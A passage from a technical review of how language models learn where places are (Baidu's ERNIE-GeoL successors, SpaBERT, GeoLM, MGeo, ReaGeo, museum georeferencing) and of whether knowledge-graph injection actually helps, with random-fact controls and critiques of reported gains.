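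A republished summary of an April 2026 post, Baidu Maps Tech Team's *How an End-to-End Geolocation Search System Bridges Recall and Ranking*, describes the closest thing to a successor. Like ERNIE-GeoL, the search system pre-trains a language model on search logs and POI records and uses S2 cells, though it isn't clear whether the model descends from ERNIE-GeoL. The main difference is that ERNIE-GeoL had to predict a POI's cell from its text, whereas the newer model receives the cell as input alongside the words. The newer model therefore doesn't have to store where a POI is, and its training can focus on which kinds of place and search go with each cell.

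The team compared several cell sizes and found that very small cells contained too few examples to learn from, while very large ones were too coarse to distinguish parts of the same city. A separate step scores the results by distance as well as meaning, giving distance more weight for "nearby coffee shop" than for a search for a famous roast-duck restaurant. Large language models help label the training data, and human checkers agreed with more than 85% of their labels.

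Other recent descriptions of Baidu Maps give general-purpose models a larger role. *AskNearby* (2025), a study of neighbourhood search, notes that Baidu Maps and Gaode Maps have added models such as DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions in ordinary language. A company text on taibo.cn describes an assistant for cars built on Wenxin X1.1, Baidu's general model, alongside a database of over 300 million POIs, more than seven times as many as in ERNIE-GeoL's graph. Baidu Maps Tech Team's *How Baidu Maps Reinvents LBS Search with Multi‑Agent AI and RL* (April 2026) describes replacing a single model call with four cooperating AI agents, because factual errors are unacceptable in the service.

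Baidu also offers its place data to other companies' models. Its open-source *Baidu Map MCP Server* lets a language model call Baidu's geocoding and place search while answering a question. The model can then get an address's coordinates from Baidu's service instead of predicting them.

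## How else have models been taught where places are?

ERNIE-GeoL predicts an address's grid cell from its text. Other teams have changed the input, the prediction target, or both. If the input includes a place's neighbours or coordinates, the model can do well by learning to combine them, and it can handle a new shop as soon as the shop is on the map. A model that has to produce coordinates from a name must have stored them, or at least those of something nearby.

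### Nearby places as a sentence

*SpaBERT* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a place to BERT by listing the named places around it. For the University of Minnesota, a program lists nearby places from OpenStreetMap in order of distance: University of Minnesota, Minneapolis, Bloom Island Park, Bell Museum and so on. This "pseudo-sentence" shows which places are nearest, but not how far away they are or in which direction. SpaBERT therefore also encodes each place's east-west and north-south distance from the central one, and adds this encoding to the vectors of the tokens in the place's name. Because the encoding changes smoothly with distance, it avoids the problems that tokenizers cause with digits.

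The researchers started with BERT's weights and trained SpaBERT on about 218,000 of these strings from London and California. They hid random tokens in one task and whole names in another. To fill in "Minneapolis" between a university and a museum, the model has to learn which places are near each other on the map.

The tests didn't check whether SpaBERT had learned such facts, because they supplied each place's neighbours. In one test, models sorted places into nine types, such as healthcare or transport. SpaBERT's F1 score was 85.2, compared with 83.5 for BERT, and the larger versions scored 87.1 and 84.1 respectively. SpaBERT scored 77.3 with one neighbour in the input and 84.3 with ten, so it was evidently using the neighbours.

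In the other test, models matched 154 names on old scanned maps of California with the right entries among 45,000 from Wikidata. SpaBERT had the right entry in its top ten 85% of the time, compared with 64% for BERT, but another generic model ranked the right entry first slightly more often than SpaBERT. Both tests used places in the regions where SpaBERT had trained. The method needs only the names and positions of a place's neighbours, so it should work elsewhere, but neither test checked this.

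### Matching text with the map

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *GeoLM*, combined these map strings with ordinary text through contrastive learning. This kind of training teaches a model to give similar vectors to two descriptions of the same thing and different vectors to descriptions of different things. Paris in Arkansas, for example, has both a Wikipedia article and a set of neighbours on the map. GeoLM reads a passage from the article and, separately, the pseudo-sentence, and produces a vector for "Paris" from each. Training pulls these two vectors together and pushes them away from those of other places. In simplified form, the loss is

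$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{right}}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where each s measures how similar the text's vector is to one place's map vector, s_right is the value for the correct place, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences matter.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the text about Paris, Arkansas, has a similarity of 0.9 with the right neighbours and 0.7 with those of Paris, France. The loss is then 0.13. If the model can't tell the two apart and both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. An unrelated town with a similarity of 0.1 would add almost nothing to either figure, so the model would learn little from it. For this reason, half of the wrong places in GeoLM's training share the right place's name.

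The text covers about 470,000 places that OpenStreetMap links to Wikipedia or Wikidata. A local pharmacy has no such link, so it can appear only as a neighbour of a better-known place.

*GeoReasoner* (Yan and Lee, 2024) kept GeoLM's design but replaced the Wikipedia passages with a single description of each place, which GPT-4 Turbo, a large commercial model, condensed from text and map data.

| Test | BERT | GeoLM | GeoReasoner |
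|---|---|---|---|
| Finding place names in news articles (F1) | 80.1 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Sorting places by type (F1) | 83.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| Linking a name in local news: right entry first | 34.6% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Linking a name in local news: right entry in top ten | 78.1% | 72.6% | 75.9% |

GeoReasoner's lead over GeoLM is probably too small to mean much. The complete GeoReasoner scored only 1.3 points higher at finding place names. Yan and Lee also trained a version without GPT-4 Turbo's descriptions. Its design is nearly the same as GeoLM's, yet it scored 81.2, which is 2.7 points below GeoLM.

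GeoLM's gains over BERT depended on the contrastive training. Without it, the model scored 74.1 at finding place names, well below BERT. Some reduced versions of ERNIE-GeoL also scored below the generic models, so here too, specialised training can make a model worse when one part is missing.

GeoLM's largest gain came on WikToR, a set of ambiguous place names in text from Wikipedia. It chose an entry within 161 kilometres of the right place 35.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for BERT. On local news, the gain was only 2.9 points. GeoLM had trained on Wikipedia passages paired with map neighbours, so it may have encountered some of WikToR's places in very similar text. SapBERT, which learned to match biomedical terms by contrastive training, reached 28.3% on WikToR without any map data. More than half of GeoLM's gain there may therefore come from the method of comparing vectors rather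 than from geography.

In these linking tests, the coordinates come from the gazetteer GeoNames. GeoLM only has to pick the candidate whose neighbours best fit the text, so it doesn't need to have learned where Paris, Arkansas, is. It could do the same for a town that was never in its training data, if the gazetteer lists the town and its surroundings.

### Roads and areas as a second input

Points on a map leave out the roads and districts that people mention when they search. *MGeo* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a project at Alibaba, which runs the map service Amap (also called Gaode), gives the example "school gate on underground road". The school's official address is on a different street, and its record doesn't mention the side gate that opens onto Underground Road. Matching the words alone therefore leads to the wrong gate, but the map shows which gate is beside the road.

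MGeo receives the words and a list of the roads and areas around the user and around each candidate POI, usually 15 to 20 of them. For each road or area, the model adds up trained vectors for its identity, its shape, its position on a grid over the city, and its spatial relation to the user or POI. The sums then go into the network alongside the words. During pre-training, the model recovers hidden words using the map, and hidden map features using the words.

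For the test, annotators wrote 90,000 queries about places in Hangzhou. The models had to rank the right point of interest (POI) first, either among 40 candidates or among all 2.8 million POIs. A fast method compares separate vectors for the query and each POI. A slower one processes the query and each POI together, which is impractical for millions of candidates.

| Share of queries with the right POI first | Fast method, 40 candidates | Slow method, 40 candidates | Fast method, all POIs |
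|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8% | 81.5% | 21.7% |
| BERT after continued pre-training on map text | 72.5% | 83.2% | 51.8% |
| BERT with MGeo | 76.0% | 85.9% | 52.7% |

The middle row shows a model trained on the same text without the map, a control that Baidu's experiments lacked. In the full search, the text accounts for 30 of the 31 points gained. The map mattered more when there were only 40 candidates. With the fast method, the text added 13.7 points and the map about 3.5 more, and with the slow method, the text added only 1.7 points and the map 2.7 more. Ding and colleagues also copied ERNIE-GeoL's training tasks, without Baidu's data, and got 82.9% with the slow method, slightly less than with the text alone.

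MGeo mostly learns to combine facts in its input, since the surroundings of every POI are supplied with the question. It should therefore handle a shop that opened yesterday on a known street. A new city would be a problem because the identity vectors and the grid are specific to Hangzhou, and the model would have to learn new ones.

*GeoGLUE* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from Alibaba's researchers, includes the Hangzhou queries in a wider benchmark of six Chinese tasks and tests five generic models of about BERT's size. All five scored 90 to 91 out of 100 at splitting formal addresses into parts, but only 65 to 68 on the shorter, looser text that people type into a map, and 66 to 70 at separating the "where" of a query from the "what" (as in "Zhuhai Doumen District" and "Gymnasium"). None of the six tasks requires coordinates, so a high score wouldn't show that a model has learned where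 places are.

### Coordinates beside the name

A simpler method is to write the coordinates into the text. Srinivasagan and Georges (2026), in *Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings*, used two language models to generate about 6,000 short texts on train journeys between 820 German stations. A program added the latitude and longitude after each station's name. During training, they hid the names but left the coordinates visible. Training took about 15 minutes on one processor.

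They then compared the distances between the stations' vectors with the distances on the ground. The correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.55 for the larger BERT and from 0.32 to 0.45 for the smaller one. It barely changed in a tiny BERT, and two multilingual models showed little or no consistent gain. Even at 0.55, distance on the ground accounts for only about 30% of the variation in distance between vectors. The training also goes from coordinates to name, while a map search needs to go from name to coordinates. It included all 820 stations, so the result doesn't show whether the method works for a new one.

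*GeoLLM* (2023) fine-tuned models to predict figures such as population density from prompts that list places near a point in OpenStreetMap. GPT-3.5 did 19% better than Llama 2 and 51% better than the much smaller RoBERTa. All three received the same kind of map data, so the larger models probably did better because of what they had learned in general pre-training.

### Writing the location as a code

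The model described in *ReaGeo* (2026) receives only an address or a search query and has to write the location as a geohash, a short code for a cell on the Earth's surface. The geohash procedure repeatedly halves the map, alternately by longitude and latitude, and records which half contains the point. Every five halvings give one character, a digit or one of 22 letters. The code for Madelia, a town in Minnesota at 44.0508° N, 94.4183° W, begins with "9zuf".

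| Code so far | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0° to 45° N | 90° to 135° W |
| 9z | 39.4° to 45° N | 90° to 101.3° W |
| 9zu | 43.6° to 45° N | 94.2° to 95.6° W |
| 9zuf | 43.9° to 44.1° N | 94.2° to 94.6° W |

ReaGeo generates nine characters, which identify a cell less than five metres wide. It generates them from left to right, so it predicts the region before the details. Each character can depend on the earlier ones, whereas ERNIE-GeoL's 33 classifiers work independently. As with S2, neighbours on either side of a cell boundary can have quite different codes. For example, the 45th parallel is a cell boundary that runs through Minneapolis, so two houses a block apart there can have codes beginning with 9 and c.

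The researchers started from Qwen2.5, a general model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on about 216,000 examples from Beijing. These came from Amap's POI records and its search logs, where the position of the POI that a user clicked served as the answer. In the first stage, the model learned to relate the place to a nearby address, for example as 100 metres south of a certain junction, and then to write the code. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each question and received a reward for each:

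$$R = \frac{\sqrt{100} - \sqrt{D}}{1000},$$

where D is the error in metres. An exact answer earns 0.01, an answer 100 metres off earns 0, and one ten kilometres off earns −0.09. This gives the model a reason to avoid large errors in particular, which ordinary word prediction doesn't. The questions in this stage had an offset of 30 to 500 metres, such as "50 meters north of" a given address.

| Share of answers within 100 metres | City | Countryside | City, with offset | Countryside, with offset |
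|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaGeo | 81.9% | 58.1% | 41.5% | 23.7% |
| Search for the most similar address | 75.3% | 51.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Tencent Maps | 69.9% | 32.8% | 11.8% | 7.3% |
| Baidu Maps | 66.4% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Max, not fine-tuned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The comparison with Baidu and Tencent is somewhat unfair to them because the correct answers come from Amap's data. If Baidu or Tencent records a building at a different point from Amap, its answer counts as less accurate. Qwen3-Max's scores are all multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the researchers gave it only about 59 questions of each kind.

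ReaGeo must have stored facts about places, since an address contains no coordinates. But its training set covered the area around every test location by design. The model could therefore often answer by recalling a nearby address, and a plain search for the most similar address came within seven points of it. In a separate Singapore experiment with the same kind of split, 65.9% of the model's answers were within 100 metres, compared with 59.2% for the best search method. Neither experiment tested the model on a district that was absent from training.

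The offset questions give better evidence that the model can combine facts. About 15% of the offsets are shorter than 100 metres, so a system that found the right address but ignored the offset would still be within 100 metres that often. ReaGeo did much better than this in the city. It also had some success with directions such as north-east, which were not in its training data, though its accuracy within 100 metres was 22.4%, compared with 32.6% for the four main directions.

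Reinforcement learning raised accuracy within 100 metres from 40.6% to 51.3% across all questions. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the reward, because this stage also seems to have been the model's first training on offset questions. Writing out the nearby address before answering added only 2.6 points.

After the first kind of training, a model that wrote geohashes was within 100 metres 68.8% of the time, almost the same as the 68.7% for one that wrote ordinary latitudes and longitudes. This is some evidence that digits are not a serious obstacle, at least for Qwen, whose tokenizer gives every digit its own token.

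The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate memorising from reasoning, and say that a larger area would need a larger model. Storage is unlikely to be the problem for one city, though all of China would be much harder. At 0.05 bits per parameter, the most pessimistic rate used above for Baidu's POIs, the positions of 216,000 places would take up about 70 million of the model's 3 billion parameters.

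### From a description to coordinates

Natural history museums have a harder version of this task. Labels from before GPS often give only a description, such as a point 10 kilometres north of Lake Wanaka and 1 kilometre north of Makarora, in New Zealand. In *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on records that had both a description and coordinates, so that it would write the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The prompt also named the country and the state or province. They trained a separate model for each region and compared each one with GEOLocate, a program that looks up the place names and applies the distances and directions.

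The second column below is the region's area divided by the number of training examples.

| Region | km² per example | Mistral, within 10 km | Mistral, within 1 km | GEOLocate, within 10 km | GEOLocate, within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | 10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 55.7% | 32.0% |
| Victoria, Australia | 11 | 81.8% | 22.8% | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| New Zealand | 13 | 70.4% | 25.4% | 45.4% | 10.5% |
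| California | 49 | 66.3% | 28.7% | 50.8% | 20.8% |
| Mexico | 87 | 75.8% | 51.4% | 29.9% | 10.4% |
| Australia | 370 | 53.8% | 9.8% | 41.9% | 6.9% |
| United States | 475 | 35.2% | 7.4% | 56.4% | 26.8% |

Fernando and colleagues conclude that large regions need far more data. When they used five times as many records for the United States, about 105,000 of them for training, accuracy rose to 61% within 10 kilometres, which beat GEOLocate, and to 17.9% within one kilometre, which did not.

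Mexico doesn't fit this explanation, since its examples are more thinly spread than California's but its results are better. Perhaps its collectors returned more often to the same sites. The researchers removed duplicate descriptions and then split the records at random, so differently worded records from one site could be in both the training and test data. This overlap would also explain why the median error in New York State was only 83 metres, which is hard to achieve by working out a position from a rough description.

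On 500 descriptions from New Zealand, the fine-tuned model's answer was within 10 kilometres of the correct location 71% of the time and within one kilometre 31% of the time. Mistral before fine-tuning reached 5% and 0.5%, and GPT-5 reached 59% and 10% with its best prompt, without any training on the task or access to a map. Models newer than GPT-5 are now available and may do better. The fine-tuned model still made some very large errors. Its average error was 52 kilometres, while the older GPT-4o averaged 45 kilometres when the prompt named the region.

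Experiments on moving a model between countries suggest most clearly that fine-tuning mainly taught it about places in the training country. A model fine-tuned on 20,700 Australian records placed only 2.3% of New Zealand descriptions within 10 kilometres of the correct location, no better than Mistral without fine-tuning. Adding about 4,000 New Zealand records raised this to 48.6%, but 5,000 New Zealand records alone gave 48.5%. If the model had mainly learned how to combine names, distances and directions, the Australian training should have helped more. The model trained only on New Zealand records did work on two other New Zealand collections, with average errors of 23 and 43 kilometres, compared with 42 on its own.

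Fernando and colleagues nevertheless argue that the model combines the clues in a description. Its estimates were within 10 kilometres of the correct location for 77% of descriptions longer than 120 characters, compared with 49% of those shorter than 30. Longer descriptions contain more distances and directions, but they also contain more place names, any of which the model might recognise. The researchers tested this more directly by deleting the distances from 59 descriptions, so that "30 miles S of Auckland City" became "S of Auckland City". The model's accuracy fell only slightly, although it should have fallen much more if the model worked out positions from the distances.

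## Is it the injected knowledge that produces the gains?

A model that scores higher after training with a knowledge graph may have gained from the facts, but the extra layers, the additional training or a helpful disturbance of its input could also be responsible. Researchers can test this by replacing the correct facts with random ones and keeping the rest of the method unchanged, much as Fernando and colleagues altered the distances in museum descriptions to see whether the score fell. If the gain remains, something other than the facts produced it.

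*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a related early control on models that use a graph to answer questions or recommend products. The researchers altered the graphs until they differed greatly from the originals in meaning and structure, and the models performed as well as before. But the researchers had looked for alterations that would preserve performance, so their result shows only that such alterations exist. Random swaps are a fairer test because they are not chosen for their effect on performance.

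### Random facts in place of the right ones

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran the control on five methods and 12 datasets. K-BERT writes triples into the sentence, Tsinghua's ERNIE and KnowBERT add entity vectors inside the network, LUKE reads entities alongside the words, and KeBioLM adds vectors from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. In the "matching" condition, each method fetched knowledge as designed. In the "random" condition, the researchers gave the model an arbitrary item from the same source in the same form, during both fine-tuning and testing. They ran each version five times from different random starting points.

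| Method and task | Plain model | Matching facts | Random facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 ± 0.18 | 93.89 ± 0.33 |
| K-BERT, finding names in financial news | 86.1 | 87.49 ± 0.08 | 87.35 ± 0.19 |
| ERNIE, sorting entities by type (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 ± 0.41 | 75.37 ± 0.31 |
| ERNIE, naming relations (TACRED) | 66.00 | 63.79 ± 3.60 | 63.73 ± 3.64 |
| ERNIE, naming relations (FewRel) | 84.89 | 87.87 ± 0.33 | 85.62 ± 0.26 |
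| KeBioLM, finding names of diseases | 84.7 | 87.96 ± 1.05 | 88.57 ± 0.92 |
| LUKE, reading comprehension | 90.9 | 92.34 ± 0.09 | 92.39 ± 0.11 |
| KnowBERT, telling word senses apart | not given | 69.53 ± 1.24 | 69.25 ± 1.09 |

The scores are F1, except for KnowBERT's, which is accuracy. Fu and colleagues made 15 such comparisons in all. Matching facts scored higher in seven, random facts in seven, and one was a tie. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. That variation could hide a benefit of 0.1 or 0.2 points, but not the 1.7 points that K-BERT's designers reported for medical terms.

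They also replaced the facts with Gaussian noise, random numbers with no content. K-BERT then scored 93.79 on medical terms, LUKE 92.33 on reading comprehension and ERNIE 75.07 on entity types. Each score was within about 0.3 points of the model's score with real facts.

FewRel is the one clear exception. ERNIE beat plain BERT there by 3.0 points with matching facts and by only 0.7 with random ones, so most of the gain depended on the right vectors. Fu and colleagues distrust this result because FewRel's answers come from Wikidata, the same source as the vectors, so the vectors may reveal the answers. ERNIE's designers had removed FewRel's facts from the graph, which makes direct copying unlikely. The vectors could still suggest a relation indirectly, since TransE places entities with similar relations in similar positions, but a knowledge graph is supposed to contribute this kind of information.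 FewRel may simply be a task on which the facts help.

### Why would a random fact help?

Fu and colleagues suggest that injection works as data augmentation, which distorts training examples so that a model can't rely on memorising them. They compared ERNIE's loss on its training examples with its loss on examples held back from training, since a large gap between the two is a sign of memorising. Matching facts, random facts and noise all narrowed the gap. Fu and colleagues present this as one of many possible explanations.

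They also fed a trained ERNIE the same sentences with matching and then with random entities. The summary vector that the classifier uses barely changed, with a similarity generally above 98%. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of the predictions were identical. By that stage the entity vectors evidently had almost no effect.

For ERNIE and LUKE, pre-training is another possible source of the gain. Both had already trained on correct facts and a great deal of Wikipedia text before Fu and colleagues made their swap, which can't undo what that training left in the weights. K-BERT is the cleanest case because it uses the graph only in fine-tuning and afterwards. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that injecting knowledge during pre-training has had some successes, and they studied fine-tuning because it takes fewer resources and is more common in practice.

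Even with K-BERT, the graph could contribute something besides its facts. If the random triples were still attached to the names that K-BERT found in the graph, the model could have located the medical terms from the triples' positions alone, which is the task. Fu and colleagues write that the random condition had no step for matching names to the graph, which would rule this out. But they also write that they changed nothing except the knowledge, which suggests the matching step remained. Testing K-BERT with a list of medical terms and no facts attached would settle the matter.

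The plain-model scores are the weakest part of the study, because Fu and colleagues took them from earlier papers. LUKE builds on RoBERTa but is compared with BERT, so the difference is weak evidence that knowledge helped. In their own runs on TACRED, ERNIE scored four points below its published result and two below plain BERT. They attribute this to known errors in the dataset, but the published scores were measured with the same errors present, and unstable fine-tuning seems a likelier cause. The comparison of matching with random facts does not rely on borrowed scores, because one team ran both versions under the same conditions.

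Bhana and van Zyl (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, ran their own baseline. They adapted K-BERT to English, used Wikidata as the graph, and ran each model ten times. On sorting news articles into four subjects, BERT got 94.60% right and K-BERT 94.65%, not a significant difference. With facts chosen by hand, K-BERT reached 95.24%, a small but clearly significant gain. On judging how similar two sentences are, neither automatically selected nor hand-picked facts helped.

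One example of a hand-picked fact is "football club" for Manchester United. One of the four subjects is sport, so the person choosing the fact comes close to supplying the answer. The experiment shows that a relevant fact can help a model of this size, but an automatic system would have to find such facts without a person judging what the task needs.

In *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that models seemed to absorb the facts injected during knowledge-enhanced pre-training, but the correctness of those facts had only a very limited effect on performance after fine-tuning. This weakens the idea that learning the facts in pre-training produces the gains. However, the result concerns only performance on later tasks, and a model can store a fact that a classification task doesn't require.

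### A smaller, cleaner graph

Fu and colleagues think the graphs are too large and complicated for a model to use during fine-tuning. To test this, they added varying numbers of triples to the end of a sentence as ordinary text. The advantage of matching facts over random ones shrank as they added more triples.

They propose injecting much less knowledge. For each name, they took the title and type from Wikidata and a broader concept from WordNet, which has 117,000 concepts, compared with more than 80 million entities in Wikidata. For example, a sentence about Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, ends with "(Grumpy Cat cat animal)".

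| F1 | Plain BERT | Concepts that match | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 ± 0.06 | 83.43 ± 0.62 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 ± 1.36 | 61.04 ± 8.84 |
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 ± 0.44 | 75.09 ± 0.53 |

They conclude that pruning is essential, but only the FewRel result is solid, and FewRel is where ERNIE's ordinary facts had also passed the test. On TACRED, the random version varied by almost nine points between runs, and the matching version beat BERT's borrowed score by half a point. On Open Entity, the gap is within the variation between runs. They also tried the method on ChatGPT with 50 TACRED sentences, and it got 44 right without facts, 44 with all the Wikidata triples and 46 with concepts.

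Larger models that receive facts in the prompt seem less sensitive to irrelevant ones. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a test of four models on 125 questions, in which the prompt always contained the chain of triples leading towards the answer. Replacing all the other triples with unrelated ones changed the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, by 0.003, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Pruning would have shortened those prompts without improving the answers. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) reports that when models proposed scientific hypotheses, a small, targeted part of a graph gave most of the benefit of the whole, while entity names alone gave almost none. Its main measures score how well the output reflects the graph, so supplying facts from the graph would be expected to help.

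### How much of the graph does a model absorb?

If random facts do as well as correct ones, models may be absorbing few of the facts. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, tried to measure how much K-Adapter and Tsinghua's ERNIE absorb. K-Adapter leaves RoBERTa's weights unchanged and trains three added layers to name the relation between two entities in a sentence.

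Their method compares the vector for each entity before and after injection. A small network learns to reproduce the new vector **h** of entity *i* from the old vectors **x** of that entity and its neighbours in the graph. In simplified form,

$$\mathbf{h}_i \approx g\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j\Big), \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1,$$

where *g* is a trained function and each weight a_ij shows how much entity *j* contributed. If the vector for Lake Huron now contains a good deal of the vector for the Great Lakes, the model has presumably absorbed the link between them. Hou and colleagues count a triple as absorbed when its weight is above 0.1. For Lake Huron and the Great Lakes it was 0.17. For the Mauna Kea Observatory and Hawaii it was 0.06, and for Barack Obama and his date of birth it was zero to 30 decimal places.

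Both models had absorbed less than 30% of the triples. Hou and colleagues then broke down K-Adapter's results for six relations with about 135,000 training sentences each.

| Relation | Share absorbed |
|---|---|
| Part of | 17.25% |
| Place of birth | 10.95% |
| Located in the administrative area | 6.13% |
| Country | 0.12% |
| Date of birth | under 0.01% |
| Date of death | under 0.01% |

This is discouraging for maps, which consist largely of numbers and of facts about which area contains which place. Hou and colleagues suspect that such models handle time and numbers badly. The training task may be a simpler explanation. K-Adapter is trained to recognise that a sentence states a date of birth, which it can do by detecting a person and a date, without storing which date belongs to whom.

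The measure also undercounts absorbed links for well-connected entities. An entity's weights add up to 1, so at most nine of them can exceed 0.1. China has thousands of neighbours in Wikidata, so nearly all of those links must count as unabsorbed when measured from China's side. A fact that RoBERTa already represented well might also fail to register, since its vectors wouldn't need to change. The 30% figure is therefore better read as a rough sign that little changed than as a count of known facts.

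Hou and colleagues found firmer support by retraining K-Adapter on only the sentences that matched absorbed triples, about 10% of the original 5.6 million. Leaving out the other five million made no measurable difference on two tests of entity types. F1 on Open Entity was 75.95 with the matching sentences alone and 75.94 with all of them, and on the second test it was 76.59 and 76.69.

They also found that triples with more training sentences were no more likely to be absorbed (a correlation of −0.0055), whereas Kandpal and colleagues, and Allen-Zhu and Li, found that repetition has a strong effect. The findings may differ because K-Adapter's training set has only about four sentences per triple on average, while Allen-Zhu and Li needed hundreds of exposures to fill a model's capacity. K-Adapter was also never trained to state the facts. The result suggests that a few more sentences of the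 same kind won't help, but it is only weak evidence about whether a thousand would.

### Which names should receive facts?

A model has probably learned enough about Beijing from ordinary text, so adding facts about it may be useless or even harmful. Several teams have therefore injected facts only for rare entities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DKPLM*, score each entity in a sentence as

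$$\text{score}(e) = \mathbb{1}[\text{freq}(e) < R] \times \text{importance}(e) \times \text{connections}(e).$$

The first factor is 1 if the entity occurs fewer than R times in the training text and 0 otherwise. Importance measures how much the sentence's vector changes when a placeholder replaces the name, and connections counts the nearby entities in the graph. According to the paper, the model then selects entities with a score below the average. As written, this rule would select the common entities, which all score 0, so the description probably contains a mistake.

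For a selected entity, DKPLM replaces the name's input vector with one built from a triple. With the triple (Beijing, is the capital of, China), the new vector for Beijing is the vector for "China" minus the vector for "is the capital of", combined with a description of the city. The model computes these vectors itself, so it needs no separate table of them. A second training task teaches it to produce one entity of the triple from the other entity and the relation. After pre-training, it runs like RoBERTa, without a graph.

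DKPLM scored 73.07 on TACRED, compared with 70.20 for RoBERTa, and 77.5 on Open Entity, compared with 75.4. When Zhang and colleagues varied which entities received facts, rare entities gave better results than common ones, and adding facts to a limited number worked better than adding them to all. But removing the selection of rare entities from the complete model lowered the scores only to 72.89 and 77.3, so selection accounts for about 0.2 points of a gain of two to three. Replacing the input vectors contributed more, 0.7 to 0.8 points.

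Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *KEHRL*, whose team overlaps with DKPLM's, compared the choices directly, using BERT.

| Entities that receive facts | Finding names (F1) | Naming relations (F1) | Judging sentiment (accuracy) | Ranking documents (score up to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 39.8 |
| All | 82.5 | 89.6 | 92.5 | 38.3 |
| Common only | 84.8 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 40.4 |
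| Rare only | 86.1 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 41.1 |

Injecting facts about all entities gave the worst results on every task, worse even than injecting none, and injecting facts only about rare entities gave the best. This is odd, because facts about common entities also helped when injected alone. The pattern suggests that the amount of injected material matters at least as much as the choice of entities. Injecting facts about a random half of the entities would have been a useful comparison.

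The gain on sentiment is also suspicious because K-BERT's triples had made no consistent difference there. The 2.3-point rise in accuracy from adding facts about rare entities may therefore come from the disturbance they cause rather than the knowledge they contain. Li and colleagues did not try random facts, and they give no margins of error for these comparisons.

KEHRL uses reinforcement learning to choose which knowledge to inject. One part chooses entities in a sentence and receives a reward when the model correctly fills in a hidden entity. A second part chooses which of those entities' triples to use and receives a reward for each correct hidden token. The complete model scored 81.9 on Open Entity and 76.0 on TACRED, compared with 74.2 and 71.8 without entity selection.

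That is a loss of 7.7 and 4.2 points, whereas DKPLM lost 0.2 on the same two datasets. Both models start from RoBERTa and then inject facts for every entity. The evidence consistently favours choosing rare entities but is mixed on whether the choice makes much difference. *Injecting Knowledge into Biomedical Pre-trained Models via Polymorphism and Synonymous Substitution* (2023) offers some support for rare entities. It describes swapping names in medical text so that rare ones appear more often in training, which produced a model that beat its baselines on several medical tasks without any change to the network.

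### Tests for a claimed gain

The obvious first check is to replace the injected facts with random ones, preferably in varying proportions. *KG4RecEval* (2024), a study of recommendation systems, proposes distorting anything from none to all of a graph's facts, because recommendations should get steadily worse if the facts matter. The test is most useful for tasks in which facts are only a means to an end. For geocoding, the answer is hardly in doubt, since a model trained on shuffled coordinates would send addresses to the wrong places. Baidu removed its journey and search-click edges but never replaced them with random ones, so its results can't show whether the model needed those particular links or just benefited from longer, more varied documents.

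For comparison, a second model should train on the same number of tokens of plain text from the same field. In Ding and colleagues' full search of Hangzhou, such text supplied nearly all of the gain. BioBERT, which trained on biomedical text without a graph, offers a similar comparison for KeBioLM. In Fu and colleagues' five medical tests, KeBioLM was clearly ahead only on disease names, and random facts did slightly better there. Matching the amount of text is important because *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that adding background knowledge to a document helped a model learn its content, but not consistently more than spending the same number of tokens on paraphrases.

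If a knowledge graph is meant to supply rare facts, the gain should be largest on test examples about rare entities, so the results need to be split by entity frequency. DKPLM and KEHRL report only averages over all test examples, although both were built around rare entities. Wang and colleagues did split KEPLER's results. They also hid the entity names in TACRED, starting with the rarest, and KEPLER still beat RoBERTa when every name was hidden, so part of its lead came from reading the rest of the sentence better.

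The last check is whether the model has lost any abilities. By Hou and colleagues' measure, about a third of the entities in both ERNIE and K-Adapter kept less than a tenth of their old vectors. K-Adapter has some protection because its output includes RoBERTa's original output. Most methods that change the weights directly lack this protection, and a gain on five specialised tasks can hide a loss elsewhere. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) tests for such harm by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on facts it did not know about popular, middling and obscure entities. Baidu tested ERNIE-GeoL only on map tasks, so its results don't show how well the model could still handle ordinary Chinese.

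## Do large models learn facts from text written out of a graph or database?

Random facts did as well as correct ones mainly in tests that scored BERT-sized models on classifying text. Researchers can test a larger model trained on sentences written from a database by asking it for the facts with nothing to look up, which is called closed-book testing. Random facts can't raise a closed-book score. Models learn facts from such sentences and improve most on little-known subjects, but one pass over the facts in English Wikipedia raised the share of right answers by only a few percentage points. The high scores come from experiments that gave a model a lot of text about a small set of facts.

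### From triples to sentences

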